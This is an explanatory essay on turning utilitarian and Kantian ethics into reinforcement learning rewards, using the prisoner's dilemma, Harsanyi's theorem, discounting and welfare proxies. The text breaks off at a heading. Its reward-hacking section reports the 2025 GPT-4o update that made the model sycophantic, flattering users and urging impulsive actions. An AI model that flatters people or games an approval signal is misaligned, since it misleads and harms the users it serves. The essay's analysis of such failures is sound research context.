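# Encoding utilitarian and Kantian ethics as reward functions for reinforcement learning agents

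## Reward functions and the two moral theories

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward, a number that its designers define. Over the past decade, computer scientists have tried to base this reward on utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, two of the main theories in moral philosophy. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, while Kantian ethics holds that an act is right if every rational person could adopt its underlying principle. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) argue in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* that a reward based on a moral theory makes values explicit and open to inspection, whereas the usual method of training language models on people's ratings of their outputs leaves those values implicit. However, designers must then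 reduce the theory to a single number for each action.

### Learning from reward

*Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) is an early proposal to treat ethical decisions as a reinforcement learning problem. It uses the textbook definitions. At each time step, the agent observes a *state*, the information about its situation that the designers make available to it, and picks an *action*. The environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number that can be positive, negative or zero. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes.

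Researchers call this set-up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state and action, and possibly on the next state. An agent that takes the same action in the same state, with the same result, therefore earns the same reward whatever it did earlier.

The agent does not aim at the largest immediate reward. It aims at the largest *return*, the sum of rewards over time, in which later rewards usually count for less:

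G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + … = Σ γᵗRₜ

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t, and the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's weight is multiplied for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of the same reward now, and a reward of 3 at every step forever gives a return of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, compared with only 6 when γ = 0.5. The *value* of a state is the agent's expected return from that state under a given policy. The value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action first and then following the policy. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

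In Q-learning, the simplest learning method, the agent keeps a table of estimated action values. After each step, it moves the relevant entry slightly towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. In policy-based methods, which researchers commonly use for language models, the agent adjusts the policy directly, so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more probable. Neither method requires the agent to understand why a reward is high or low, so any moral content in the training must come through the reward function.

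Cake or Death, a deliberately absurd problem that Abel and colleagues' paper takes from Stuart Armstrong, shows how much the choice of reward values can affect an agent's behavior. The agent assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that baking people cakes is ethical and that killing people is. It can bake a cake for one person, kill three people, or ask a companion which hypothesis is true and act on the answer. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, killing earns 3 if killing is ethical, and a wrong choice earns 0. The expected return is therefore 0.5 for baking at once, 1.5 for killing at once, and 2 for asking first. The best policy is to ask, which Abel and colleagues reasonably call sensible, but only because asking carries no penalty and the answer is reliable. Without that option, the best policy is to kill three people despite a 50% chance that killing is wrong, because the reward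 function has no penalty for a wrongful killing.

Abel and colleagues treat the correct ethical standard as a hidden fact about the environment that the agent has to discover from people's answers, demonstrations or feedback, rather than writing a particular moral theory into the reward. They criticize older rule-based systems because programmers must supply every ethical rule in advance, which leaves an agent no way to act well while it is still unsure what is right. They suggest maximizing some combination of people's preferences, which they describe as a utilitarian view, only as one possible way to settle conflicts between teachers. Encoding a theory directly starts instead from what the theory claims.

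### The parts of utilitarianism

Utilitarianism goes back to Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. In its best-known version, act utilitarianism, each person should do whatever produces the greatest total well-being. The economist Amartya Sen separated this principle into three claims.

Utilitarianism combines three claims. The first, *consequentialism*, is that whether an act is right depends only on its outcome. If a lie and a true statement would have exactly the same results, they are morally equal. The second, *welfarism*, is that the only feature of an outcome that matters is how well off individuals are in it. A broken promise counts against an outcome only to the extent that it leaves someone worse off. The third, *sum-ranking*, is that outcomes are compared by adding up everyone's welfare, with the same weight for each person. If one act leaves two people with welfare of 5 and 5,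 and another leaves them with 9 and 2, the utilitarian prefers the second because its total is 11 rather than 10. It makes no difference which of the two gets the 9 or whether one of them is the person choosing.

A reward function can be consequentialist without being utilitarian, because it can judge outcomes without summing people's welfare. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, list several such rewards. One kind depends on the gap between a player's own payoff and the others', and another equals the payoff of whoever does worst. If the first kind penalizes the gap, both would favour payoffs of 5 and 5 over 9 and 2, even though 9 and 2 have the larger total. Some objections to utilitarianism concern only the summing. For example, a large total can hide a badly-off minority, and combining people's welfare in a different way partly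 addresses that problem. But no such change can answer the objection that certain acts are wrong even when they would make things better for everyone concerned, because that is an objection to consequentialism itself.

### Kant's two formulas

Immanuel Kant set out the core of his theory in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He assesses the *maxim*, the principle on which a person acts, rather than the outcome or, strictly speaking, the outward act. A maxim states what the person does, in what circumstances and for what end. One of his examples is roughly that when I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay, though I know that I never will. Kant held that a single supreme principle, the categorical imperative, governs all maxims. He stated it in several ways, two of which dominate later discussion.

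The *formula of universal law* requires one to act only on a maxim that one can at the same time will to become a universal law. In *universalization*, the procedure for applying the formula, one states the maxim, imagines a world in which everyone acts on it, and asks whether one could consistently will that world along with one's own maxim. A maxim of making lying promises to get money fails because, if everyone in need made such promises, no lender would believe them and they could not get anyone money. A maxim of never helping anybody also fails. A world in which everyone followed it could exist, but Kant argues that nobody can rationally will it, since each of us will have ends that we cannot reach without others.

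Kant's test is whether the person could will the universal version of the maxim without contradiction. A loss of welfare is not by itself a contradiction, so the test is not a forecast of bad results. *Rule utilitarianism*, a relative of act utilitarianism, does rely on such a forecast, because it favors the rules whose general acceptance would produce the most welfare. A long-standing difficulty with Kant's test is that the result can depend on how the maxim is worded. With enough detail about the time, the place and the borrower's name, almost any maxim can pass, which is one reason philosophers still argue about what counts as a person's real maxim.

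The *formula of humanity* requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always at the same time as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" matters because using someone as a means is not always wrong. A customer who uses a plumber to fix a tap wrongs nobody, because the plumber has agreed to the job for his own reasons. The lying borrower uses the lender in a way the lender could not agree to, because the plan works only if the lender does not know what it is.

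Kant derives two kinds of duties from these formulas. *Perfect duties*, such as the duty not to make lying promises, require or forbid specific acts and allow no exceptions to suit one's inclinations. *Imperfect duties* require a person to adopt an end, such as the happiness of others or the development of their own talents, but leave latitude about when, how and how much to do for it. On a common reading, maxims that violate perfect duties could not exist as universal laws, while maxims that violate imperfect duties could exist as universal laws but nobody could rationally will them as such. This difference complicates writing a reward function. A lie happens at an identifiable step, but there is often no particular step at which someone fails in the duty to help others, since a person may decline to help on Monday, help on Thursday and have done nothing wrong.

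Kant's ethics is one of several *deontological* theories, which hold that some acts are required or forbidden independently of their results. *Elements and Types of Utilitarianism*, an online introduction, describes deontology as following a system of rules, such as "Do Not Lie" and "Do Not Steal". A deontologist can take these rules from scripture or a professional code without accepting Kant's theory. Kant offers a test meant to show which principles should count as rules. He also claims that an act has moral worth only if the person does it because it is right.

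Computer scientists have mostly encoded much less than that. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023), the "Deontological" agent follows one norm, which is not to defect against a player who cooperated on the previous move. The paper cites Kant for this kind of morality and describes it as not contradicting a society's external norms. That description fits some deontologists, but it is close to the reverse of Kant's view that moral law binds people through their own reason and that a society's customs have no such authority. The norm comes from research on how people actually cooperate. None of this makes it a bad norm, and the paper acknowledges that its rewards are simplified, but the agent's success or failure is evidence about that one rule and only very indirectly about Kant's theory.

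### Consequence-based and act-based reward

Rewards can also be classified by how the designer computes them, whichever theory they encode. A *consequence-based reward* depends on what happens to people after an action. The utilitarian encoding, which adds up everyone's payoffs, is the standard example. An *act-based reward* depends on the kind of action the agent takes in its situation, regardless of what follows. Most deontological encodings are act-based, and they typically penalize the agent for breaking a rule. Tennant and colleagues make much the same distinction in both of their 2023 papers, using the terms "consequentialist" and "norm-based".

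In a hypothetical case, a patient asks a care robot whether a test result was bad. A consequence-based reward might measure the patient's well-being over the following week and give +2 for a comforting lie and −1 for the truth. An act-based reward might give −5 for any false statement and 0 otherwise. If the patient always finds out about the lie and suffers for it, the consequence-based reward for lying drops, perhaps below the reward for the truth, while the act-based reward stays at −5.

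The two differ in that sensitivity to effects, but the mathematical form of the function does not show it. As Abel and colleagues note, one can always turn a reward that depends on the next state into one that depends only on the current state and action, by averaging over the next states that the action might bring about. A consequence-based reward can therefore be written as a table of numbers for states and actions, just like an act-based one, and to tell them apart one has to know how the designer arrived at the entries.

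Neither consequence-based nor act-based rewards belong to a single moral theory. The worst-off-player reward is consequence-based but not utilitarian. In their 2023 game study, Tennant and colleagues also trained a "Virtue-kindness" agent, which earns a fixed bonus whenever it cooperates. They meant this act-based reward to represent virtue ethics, but a rule utilitarian who believed that cooperation generally makes people better off could write the same one. Whether every moral theory has a reward function that captures it is a separate and harder question.

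### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Much of the work on moral rewards uses a single small game. In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, at the same moment and without communicating, to *cooperate* or to *defect*. The payoffs in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* are as follows, with the agent's payoff first in each pair:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
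| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent gets more by defecting whatever the other player does. It gets 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The same is true for the other player, but if both defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. The 2023 papers by the same group use slightly different numbers (2 each when both defect, 4 for the defector and 1 for the cooperator when only one does). The order of the outcomes is the same but the totals differ, so figures from the two sets of experiments are not directly comparable.

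The payoff is what the game awards a player, while the reward is what the agent trains on. For a selfish agent, the two are the same. Designers give a moral agent a different reward, which they may compute from both players' payoffs or without using payoffs at all.

In the *iterated* prisoner's dilemma, the players meet repeatedly, and each can respond to the other's earlier moves. Tennant and colleagues define the state as the two players' previous moves, so there are only four states. A deterministic policy chooses one move for each state, which gives sixteen possible policies. The norm against defecting on a cooperator depends on the other player's last move, which the state includes, so a reward based on the norm is Markov. A reward based on what somebody did ten rounds ago would not be Markov with this state.

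The other player in these experiments is often *tit-for-tat*, a fixed strategy that cooperates in the first round and then repeats its opponent's previous move. Tennant and colleagues chose it as a training partner because it is forgiving, defends itself and is easy to interpret. A purely selfish agent that always cooperates against tit-for-tat gets 3 per round, for a return of 3/(1 − γ). If it always defects, it gets 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a return of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). If it alternates, starting with defection, it gets 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, for a return of 4/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.9 these returns are 30, 13 and about 21. Always cooperating beats both alternatives whenever γ is above 1/3.

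A selfish agent that gives even moderate weight to future rewards therefore does best by cooperating with tit-for-tat. Cooperation against this opponent is weak evidence that a moral reward has had an effect, unless a selfish agent trained in the same way behaves differently. An opponent that always cooperates is a better test, because the selfish agent then does best by defecting, which earns it 4 in every round, whatever its discount factor.

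## Utilitarianism as a reward for total welfare

The usual way to turn utilitarianism into a reward is to give the agent, after each action, the sum of everyone's welfare. If the agent's actions affect n people, and wᵢ(t) is the welfare of person i at step t, the reward for that step is

Rₜ = w₁(t) + w₂(t) + … + wₙ(t)

Tennant and colleagues use the two-player version in their 2023 game study, where the agent's reward in each round is its own payoff plus its opponent's. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, the sum is 6 when both players cooperate, 5 when only one does and 4 when neither does. Cooperating therefore adds 1 to the reward whatever the other player does, even though a cooperator who meets a defector gets the worst personal payoff. The study also covers the volunteer's dilemma, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, and the stag hunt, in which cooperation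 gives the highest payoff but only if both players choose it. In these games too, cooperating raises the sum whatever the other player does, by 1 in some cases and by 5 in others.

An agent with this reward does best by cooperating even with a player who always defects. Cooperating is also the right choice under act utilitarianism if the payoffs represent welfare and the game has no further effects.

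Some researchers use the mean instead of the sum. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) call rewards proportional to the group's mean reward "prosocial". With two players, the mean is half the sum, so the best policy is the same.

The formula looks easy in a game because each player's welfare is already a number. Outside a game, designers have to find a way to measure welfare in a unit common to different people, choose a zero point and decide how much weight to give future welfare.

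### A common unit for different people

The following table gives the total reward in the prisoner's dilemma when the two players' payoffs use the same unit and when one player's payoffs are ten times larger.

| | Plain sum | Agent's payoffs × 10 | Other player's payoffs × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 6 | 33 | 33 |
| **Only the agent cooperates** | 5 | 14 | 41 |
| **Only the other player cooperates** | 5 | 41 | 14 |
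| **Both defect** | 4 | 22 | 22 |

If the agent's own payoffs are multiplied by ten, defecting earns more than cooperating whether the other player cooperates (41 instead of 33) or defects (22 instead of 14). Any factor above two is enough to change the best act from cooperation to defection. Multiplying the other player's payoffs by ten instead strengthens the case for cooperation.

Multiplying all of a selfish player's payoffs by ten doesn't change which is largest, so the player behaves the same way. Watching how players choose for themselves therefore can't show which scale is right for comparing them. The economist John Harsanyi explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) that different people's utilities can't be added unless they are in the same units. His example is a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. To decide which friend should have it, one asks who would enjoy it most,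 which requires comparing one person's gain with another's. Utilitarianism requires such comparisons of gains and losses, but not of how well off people are overall. A reward equal to the worst-off player's payoff requires comparing how well off the players are instead, to identify who is worst off.

Harsanyi also gave the best-known argument for adding up people's utilities. His aggregation theorem, from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), starts with a way of measuring one person's utility through gambles. The person's worst outcome has utility 0 and their best has utility 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p that makes the person indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst.

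The theorem has three premises. The first two are that each individual's ranking of risky prospects and the moral ranking all follow expected utility theory, meaning that each orders prospects by the probability-weighted average utility of their outcomes. The third, the *Pareto* condition, is that a prospect at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good morally, and is morally better if it is also better for someone. Harsanyi derived from these premises that the moral value of a prospect is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

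Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs almost no mathematics. Suppose that an apple has utility 0.6 for Ann and a strawberry has utility 0.8 for Bob. Let x be the moral value of giving each of them that fruit, on a scale from 0 (both get their worst outcome) to 1 (both get their best). Now compare two coin tosses:

- In the first, either both of them get their fruit or both get their worst outcome.
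- In the second, one of them gets their fruit and the other gets their worst outcome, and the coin decides who.

Ann has a 50% chance of getting her apple in both tosses, and Bob has a 50% chance of getting his strawberry, so by the Pareto condition the two tosses are equally good. The first is worth x/2. The second is worth half the value of only Ann getting her fruit plus half the value of only Bob getting his, so x is the sum of the values of those two outcomes. A similar substitution shows that the value of giving only Ann her fruit is 0.6 times a weight W_A, the moral value of Ann getting her best outcome while Bob gets his worst. Likewise, the value of giving only Bob his fruit is 0.8 times a corresponding weight W_B, so x = 0.6·W_A + 0.8·W_B.

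An agent that maximizes expected return already ranks risky prospects by an expected value, so it satisfies the second premise. Designers who also accept the Pareto condition and measure each person's utility through gambles must use some weighted sum of those utilities as the reward.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the premises leave no room for fairness in how a benefit is allocated. If Ann and Bob have equal claims to one indivisible good, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to Ann, but the expected weighted sum is the same either way, so an agent trained on summed welfare would have no reason to toss the coin.

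Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights W_A and W_B. They come from the moral ranking, and Ann's and Bob's own preferences do not fix them. The plain sum and the sum with one player's payoffs multiplied by ten both satisfy his premises. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi on other points but accepts that he establishes at most a weighted utilitarianism. Adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being, would put everyone on the same scale. But applying that principle requires knowing when Ann and Bob are at the same level, which is already a comparison between people.

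Harsanyi argued that we compare different people's welfare all the time, by estimating how someone with another person's tastes and history would feel, and that a fallible estimate is still meaningful. Ng also defends these comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, using the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. If every such increase counts the same, it provides a common unit. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that a more sensitive person then gains more welfare from the same improvement in circumstances.

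A programmer who takes the shortcut of scaling each person's welfare from 0 at their worst outcome to 1 at their best, then adding, is also making a moral decision, and often a bad one. If the agent's choices affect whether Ann gets a slightly nicer lunch and whether Bob can walk, this scaling counts the improvement in Ann's lunch as much as Bob's ability to walk.

The theorem also leaves open whether the utilities in the sum are amounts of well-being, an objection that Amartya Sen and John Weymark both raised. The gamble method yields a number that orders risky prospects correctly, but that number might be, for instance, the square root of the person's well-being. In the earlier choice between welfare levels of 5 and 5 and levels of 9 and 2, the plain sum favors 9 and 2, but the sum of square roots favors 5 and 5, by about 4.47 to 4.41. Summing a function that, like the square root, flattens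 as well-being rises gives *prioritarianism*, the view that gains matter more when they go to people who are worse off. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, the theorem ties the attitude to inequality to the attitude to risk. The utilitarian sum requires that a 50-50 gamble between doubling someone's well-being and reducing it to zero be exactly as good for that person as keeping what they have.

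Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to give it one. This may well settle the dispute among philosophers, but it is less helpful to a designer, who starts with a quantity that already has a scale, such as income, a pain score or a survey answer. The choice between adding up that quantity directly and adding up a curved function of it affects which policy receives the most reward.

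### Welfare now and welfare later

Classical utilitarians give equal weight to times as well as to people, so a toothache next year matters as much as one today. A discount factor γ below 1 departs from this by giving later welfare less weight. With γ = 0.99, welfare 69 steps away counts half as much as welfare now, and with γ = 0.9 the weight halves in under seven steps. How much this matters depends on how long a step lasts. If a step is a day, γ = 0.99 gives welfare a year from now about 2.6% of its present weight. The agent would then impose a loss on 39 people next year to spare one person the same loss today.

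Discounting can also reverse an ordinary decision. Suppose a health agent can either relieve an illness, for a gain of 10 now, or prevent one, for a gain of 1 at every later step. With γ = 0.9, prevention is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, so the agent chooses relief. With γ = 0.99, prevention is worth 99, so it chooses prevention.

The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that, from an impartial point of view, the time at which a person lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. Frank Ramsey, in his 1928 article on how much a nation should save, called discounting later enjoyments ethically indefensible and attributed it to a weak imagination. Both objected to discounting welfare itself. Economists have a separate reason to discount money, which is that it can earn interest, but that reason does not apply to a reward that is already meant to represent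 welfare.

Designers discount future rewards mainly to keep returns finite. In a task that never ends, a policy that yields 1 at every step and one that yields 2 both have an infinite undiscounted return, so the agent cannot compare them. Tasks of fixed length do not have this problem. Tennant and colleagues train their agents with γ = 0.90 but score the results by adding both players' payoffs over 10,000 rounds without discounting. Welfare fifty rounds ahead therefore gets about half a percent of its full weight in training but full weight in the score. This mismatch does not harm the utilitarian agent in their games, because cooperating raises the total immediately, but it could do a great deal of harm in a task whose benefits come late.

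An agent can treat all times alike in an endless task by maximizing the *average reward*, the total over T steps divided by T as T grows without limit. This correctly ranks 2 per step above 1 per step, but it ignores temporary differences in welfare. A policy that causes a famine in the first year has the same long-run average as one that doesn't, if welfare is identical afterward. A tie-breaking rule can fix this by comparing the accumulated differences between policies with equal averages. Ramsey did something similar when he minimized the total shortfall from the best attainable level of enjoyment, which he called bliss.

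Another reply treats the discount factor as the chance that the process continues. Suppose that after every step the process ends with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent does. Step t then happens with probability γᵗ, so the expected undiscounted sum of welfare is Σ γᵗRₜ, the same as the discounted return. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore treats all welfare equally if the world has a 1% chance of ending after each step. Sidgwick allowed for discounting of this kind, since he accepted that effects on later generations are more uncertain.

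The mathematics is sound, but it justifies only the discount factor that matches the real risk. If steps are days, a 1% risk per step gives the world about a 2.6% chance of surviving the year. A 1% risk per year would call for a daily γ of about 0.99997. The risk must also be a risk to the welfare being counted. The chance that the operator will switch off a care robot next month is no reason to give less weight to patients' welfare then, because the patients will still be there. If the agent's actions affect the risk, a constant γ misrepresents it, and the designers have to include the risk in their model of the environment instead.

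Designers who want to respect people's own attitudes to delay face a further complication. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) describes a household robot that serves a married couple, Alice and Bob, who may differ in how patient they are. If Alice discounts at 0.9 and Bob at 0.99, and they start with equal weights, then after twenty steps Bob's welfare counts nearly seven times as much as Alice's. Because the relative weights depend on how much time has passed, no Markov reward can reproduce them unless the designers add a clock to the state. Applying one γ to everybody avoids this problem but overrides the time preference of at least one of them.

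### Where zero lies

In an endless task with a fixed set of n people and discount factor γ, adding a constant c to everyone's welfare does not change the best policy, because every policy's return rises by the same amount, nc/(1 − γ). This fits Harsanyi's observation that utilitarians do not need to measure different people's utilities from comparable zero points. Other consequence-based rewards can be more sensitive to an added constant. Tennant and colleagues' equality reward is 1 minus the gap between the two payoffs divided by their sum, so payoffs of 4 and 1 give 0.4. If both players receive 10 more, the reward rises to 0.88, although the gap is the same.

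The summed reward loses this advantage when the agent can end the episode. If the episode lasts T steps, the constant adds nc(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the discounted return, and this amount depends on T. Suppose an agent mediates between two neighbors and the episode ends when they settle. On a scale where 0 is neutral, each has a welfare of −1 while the dispute lasts. The reward is −2 per step, and the agent does best by getting them to settle as soon as it can. Suppose instead that the designers use a survey scale from 0 to 10 with 5 as neutral. The neighbors are as unhappy as before, but each scores 4, so the reward is 8 per step. With γ = 0.9, the agent's return is 8 if they settle after one step and 80 if they never settle.

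The encoding causes the problem in this case, because the formula sets the neighbors' welfare to 0 as soon as the agent's job is over. The designers could fix it by continuing to count the neighbors' welfare after the settlement. That fix isn't available when the episode ends because somebody dies. Zero then has to mark the level of welfare at which continuing to live is neither good nor bad for the person. Where to set that level is a hard moral question that utilitarianism faces even without a reward function, and a designer who picks 0 because the survey's scale starts there answers it unintentionally.

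The same problem appears when the agent's actions affect how many people exist, for instance through health policy or settlement planning. Suppose one future has 10 people, each with a welfare of 6, and another has 25 people, each with a welfare of 3. The totals are 60 and 75, so a reward for total welfare is higher for the larger population. If the neutral level on this scale is actually 2 rather than 0, each person's welfare relative to neutral is 2 lower. The totals become 40 and 25, and the reward is higher for the smaller population.

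*Average utilitarianism*, which ranks outcomes by mean welfare per person, avoids this sensitivity. The averages are 6 and 3 before the change and 4 and 1 after it, so the order stays the same. Harsanyi says that there are arguments for using the mean, and that the mean and the sum rank outcomes the same way whenever the number of people is constant. His theorem can't be used to choose between them because, as Greaves presents it, it applies to a fixed population.

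Average welfare is a flawed reward at each step, however, because an agent can earn more by getting rid of people whose lives are good but below average. If two people have a welfare of 9 and 5, the mean is 7, and it rises to 9 if the second person dies. Philosophers normally average over the whole lives of everyone who ever lives, so that an early death counts as a loss for the person who dies. But this requires a record of everyone who has lived so far, which the sum of present welfare does not. Total utilitarianism has its own well-known difficulty, which Derek Parfit named the *repugnant conclusion*: for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living has a higher total. A summed reward has the same problem, but it matters only if the agent can influence population size. In Tennant and colleagues' games, which have two players and 10,000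 rounds, the agent has no such influence.

### Proxies for welfare

All of this assumes that the agent's reward is people's actual welfare, which no sensor can measure. Designers have to substitute something observable, such as survey answers, purchases or clicks, or use a model that predicts welfare from people's comparisons of outcomes. These signals are noisy and often late, which affects learning, and even a precise, immediate signal may measure something other than welfare.

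More careful measures also rest on assumptions. In the *time trade-off* method from health economics, a state of health gets the value 1/n if living n years in it is as good as living one year in good health. This assumes that welfare adds up over the years of a life. In the *person trade-off* method, respondents judge how many people in one condition would balance one person in another. This assumes from the start that welfare adds up across people, which is what Harsanyi wanted to prove.

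Researchers use the term *reward hacking* when an agent does well on such a substitute, the *proxy*, and badly on what the designers really wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

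J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from some policy π′ to another policy π raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but lower on the true reward (1 versus 2). If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because no combination of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

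The rooms can stand for people. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is like a welfare measure that leaves out everyone who does not answer the survey. The second part of the example corresponds to the problem of units. Suppose the rooms' true values are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, but the proxy gives 1 for each. The proxy then ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, by 2 to 1, although the kitchen is truly worth more, by 3 to 2.5. If the true values were 1, 1.5 and 2, the same proxy would be safe.

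Such safe cases depend on the robot having only a few fixed options. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is available, including those that choose at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. For example, suppose the proxy ignores the kitchen, and one robot always cleans only the attic while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The first scores 1 on the proxy and the second 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9. The general proof relies on a policy's return being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. When policies can vary continuously, two such sums that never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders must rank all policies the same way, unless one sum is constant.

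For summed welfare, this means that an error in one person's scale, or leaving one person out of the sum, makes the reward hackable in principle unless the error happens to leave the ranking of policies unchanged. This does not predict that hacking will occur. Skalse and colleagues consider their definition arguably too strict, and it counts pairs of policies that no training process would ever come across. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test that is easier to apply to real systems, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true return than some base policy, such as the system's behavior before the optimization.

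A case from 2025 comes close to meeting that test. On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals combined, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

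OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and released the model anyway. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because OpenAI judged the results partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

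This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so one cannot attribute the whole effect to the approval signal. No one measured users' welfare before and after, so the claim that the new version was worse rests on OpenAI's judgment, though its decision to withdraw a model that had tested well makes that judgment fairly credible. OpenAI was not trying to implement utilitarianism, but someone who wanted to reward welfare would be tempted to use a measure like user approval because it is easy to collect, plentiful and usually informative.

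*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier post in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A higher discount factor would not have solved that problem, because people rate a response soon after they read it. If the advice harms them a month later, that harm never enters the sum of rewards.

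## Kantian duties as rewards and penalties

A Kantian reward requires a description of what the agent is doing, whereas a reward for total welfare requires a measure of how well people are doing. Kant judges the maxim, which includes the purpose of the act, but a standard reward function takes only a state and an action. Researchers have tried to get around this by penalizing one particular forbidden act, by asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way, and by checking whether an act uses someone merely as a means.

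### One rule with a penalty

The simplest of these encodings is the reward that Tennant and colleagues gave their "Deontological" agent in the 2023 game study:

Rₜ = −ξ if the agent defects at step t and the other player cooperated at step t − 1

Rₜ = 0 otherwise

They set ξ, the penalty size, to 5, about as large as the highest payoff in their games. The agent's own payoff is not part of the formula, so the same policies are best for any positive ξ. The size matters only when designers add other terms to the reward.

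The highest possible return is 0, which the agent gets by never defecting right after the other player has cooperated. In the two states where the other player has just defected, cooperating and defecting both earn 0. Four of the sixteen deterministic policies, including always cooperating and tit-for-tat, are therefore optimal against any opponent.

Some of the tied policies lead to bad outcomes. The table shows how an agent can fare against tit-for-tat from different starting points, with C for cooperating, D for defecting and γ = 0.9.

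| Previous round | Agent's moves | Tit-for-tat's moves | Agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | C, C, C, C, … | C, C, C, C, … | 0 |
| Both defected | D, D, D, D, … | D, D, D, D, … | 0 |
| Agent cooperated, tit-for-tat defected | D, C, D, C, … | C, D, C, D, … | 0 |
| Both cooperated | D, D, D, D, … | C, D, D, D, … | −9.5 |

An agent that starts after a mutual defection can defect forever without a penalty, because tit-for-tat keeps defecting in reply. Permanent mutual defection then has the same return as permanent cooperation, although the players' payoffs total 4 per round instead of 6. In the third row, the agent defects in exactly the rounds in which tit-for-tat cooperates, and it still receives no penalty, because the penalty depends on the other player's previous move. Only an agent that abandons established cooperation receives a penalty, in each of the first two rounds.

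Tennant and colleagues report that their trained agent never defected in the prisoner's dilemma, even against a selfish opponent that always defected. The reward cannot explain this, because all the estimates in the agent's table started at 0, and the estimates for both moves after the other player defects stay at exactly 0 throughout training. The agent's preference for cooperating in those states must have come from how the program chooses between equal numbers.

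Whether the tie is a flaw depends on what the reward is meant to represent. The reward accurately encodes the norm against defecting on a cooperator. Deontological theories sort acts into forbidden, required and merely permitted ones, and most everyday acts are merely permitted. A reward of 0 for everything the norm does not forbid reflects this. Adding a bonus for cooperating with someone who has just defected would create a new duty.

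The tie is harder to defend as an account of Kant's ethics. Someone who defects for 10,000 rounds and never offers to cooperate is acting on something close to the maxim of never helping anybody, but does nothing wrong in any particular round. A penalty for going, say, twenty rounds without an offer would come closer to Kant's view, but the designers would have to add a count of those rounds to the state.

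The norm is also too lenient for Kant because it protects only players who have just cooperated. Kant's argument against lying promises makes no exception for dishonest lenders, and in a late essay he denied that one may lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. Finally, the penalty is the same whether the agent defects out of greed, by accident or to stop the other player from doing something terrible, whereas Kant's theory treats these as different maxims.

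### If the other player did the same

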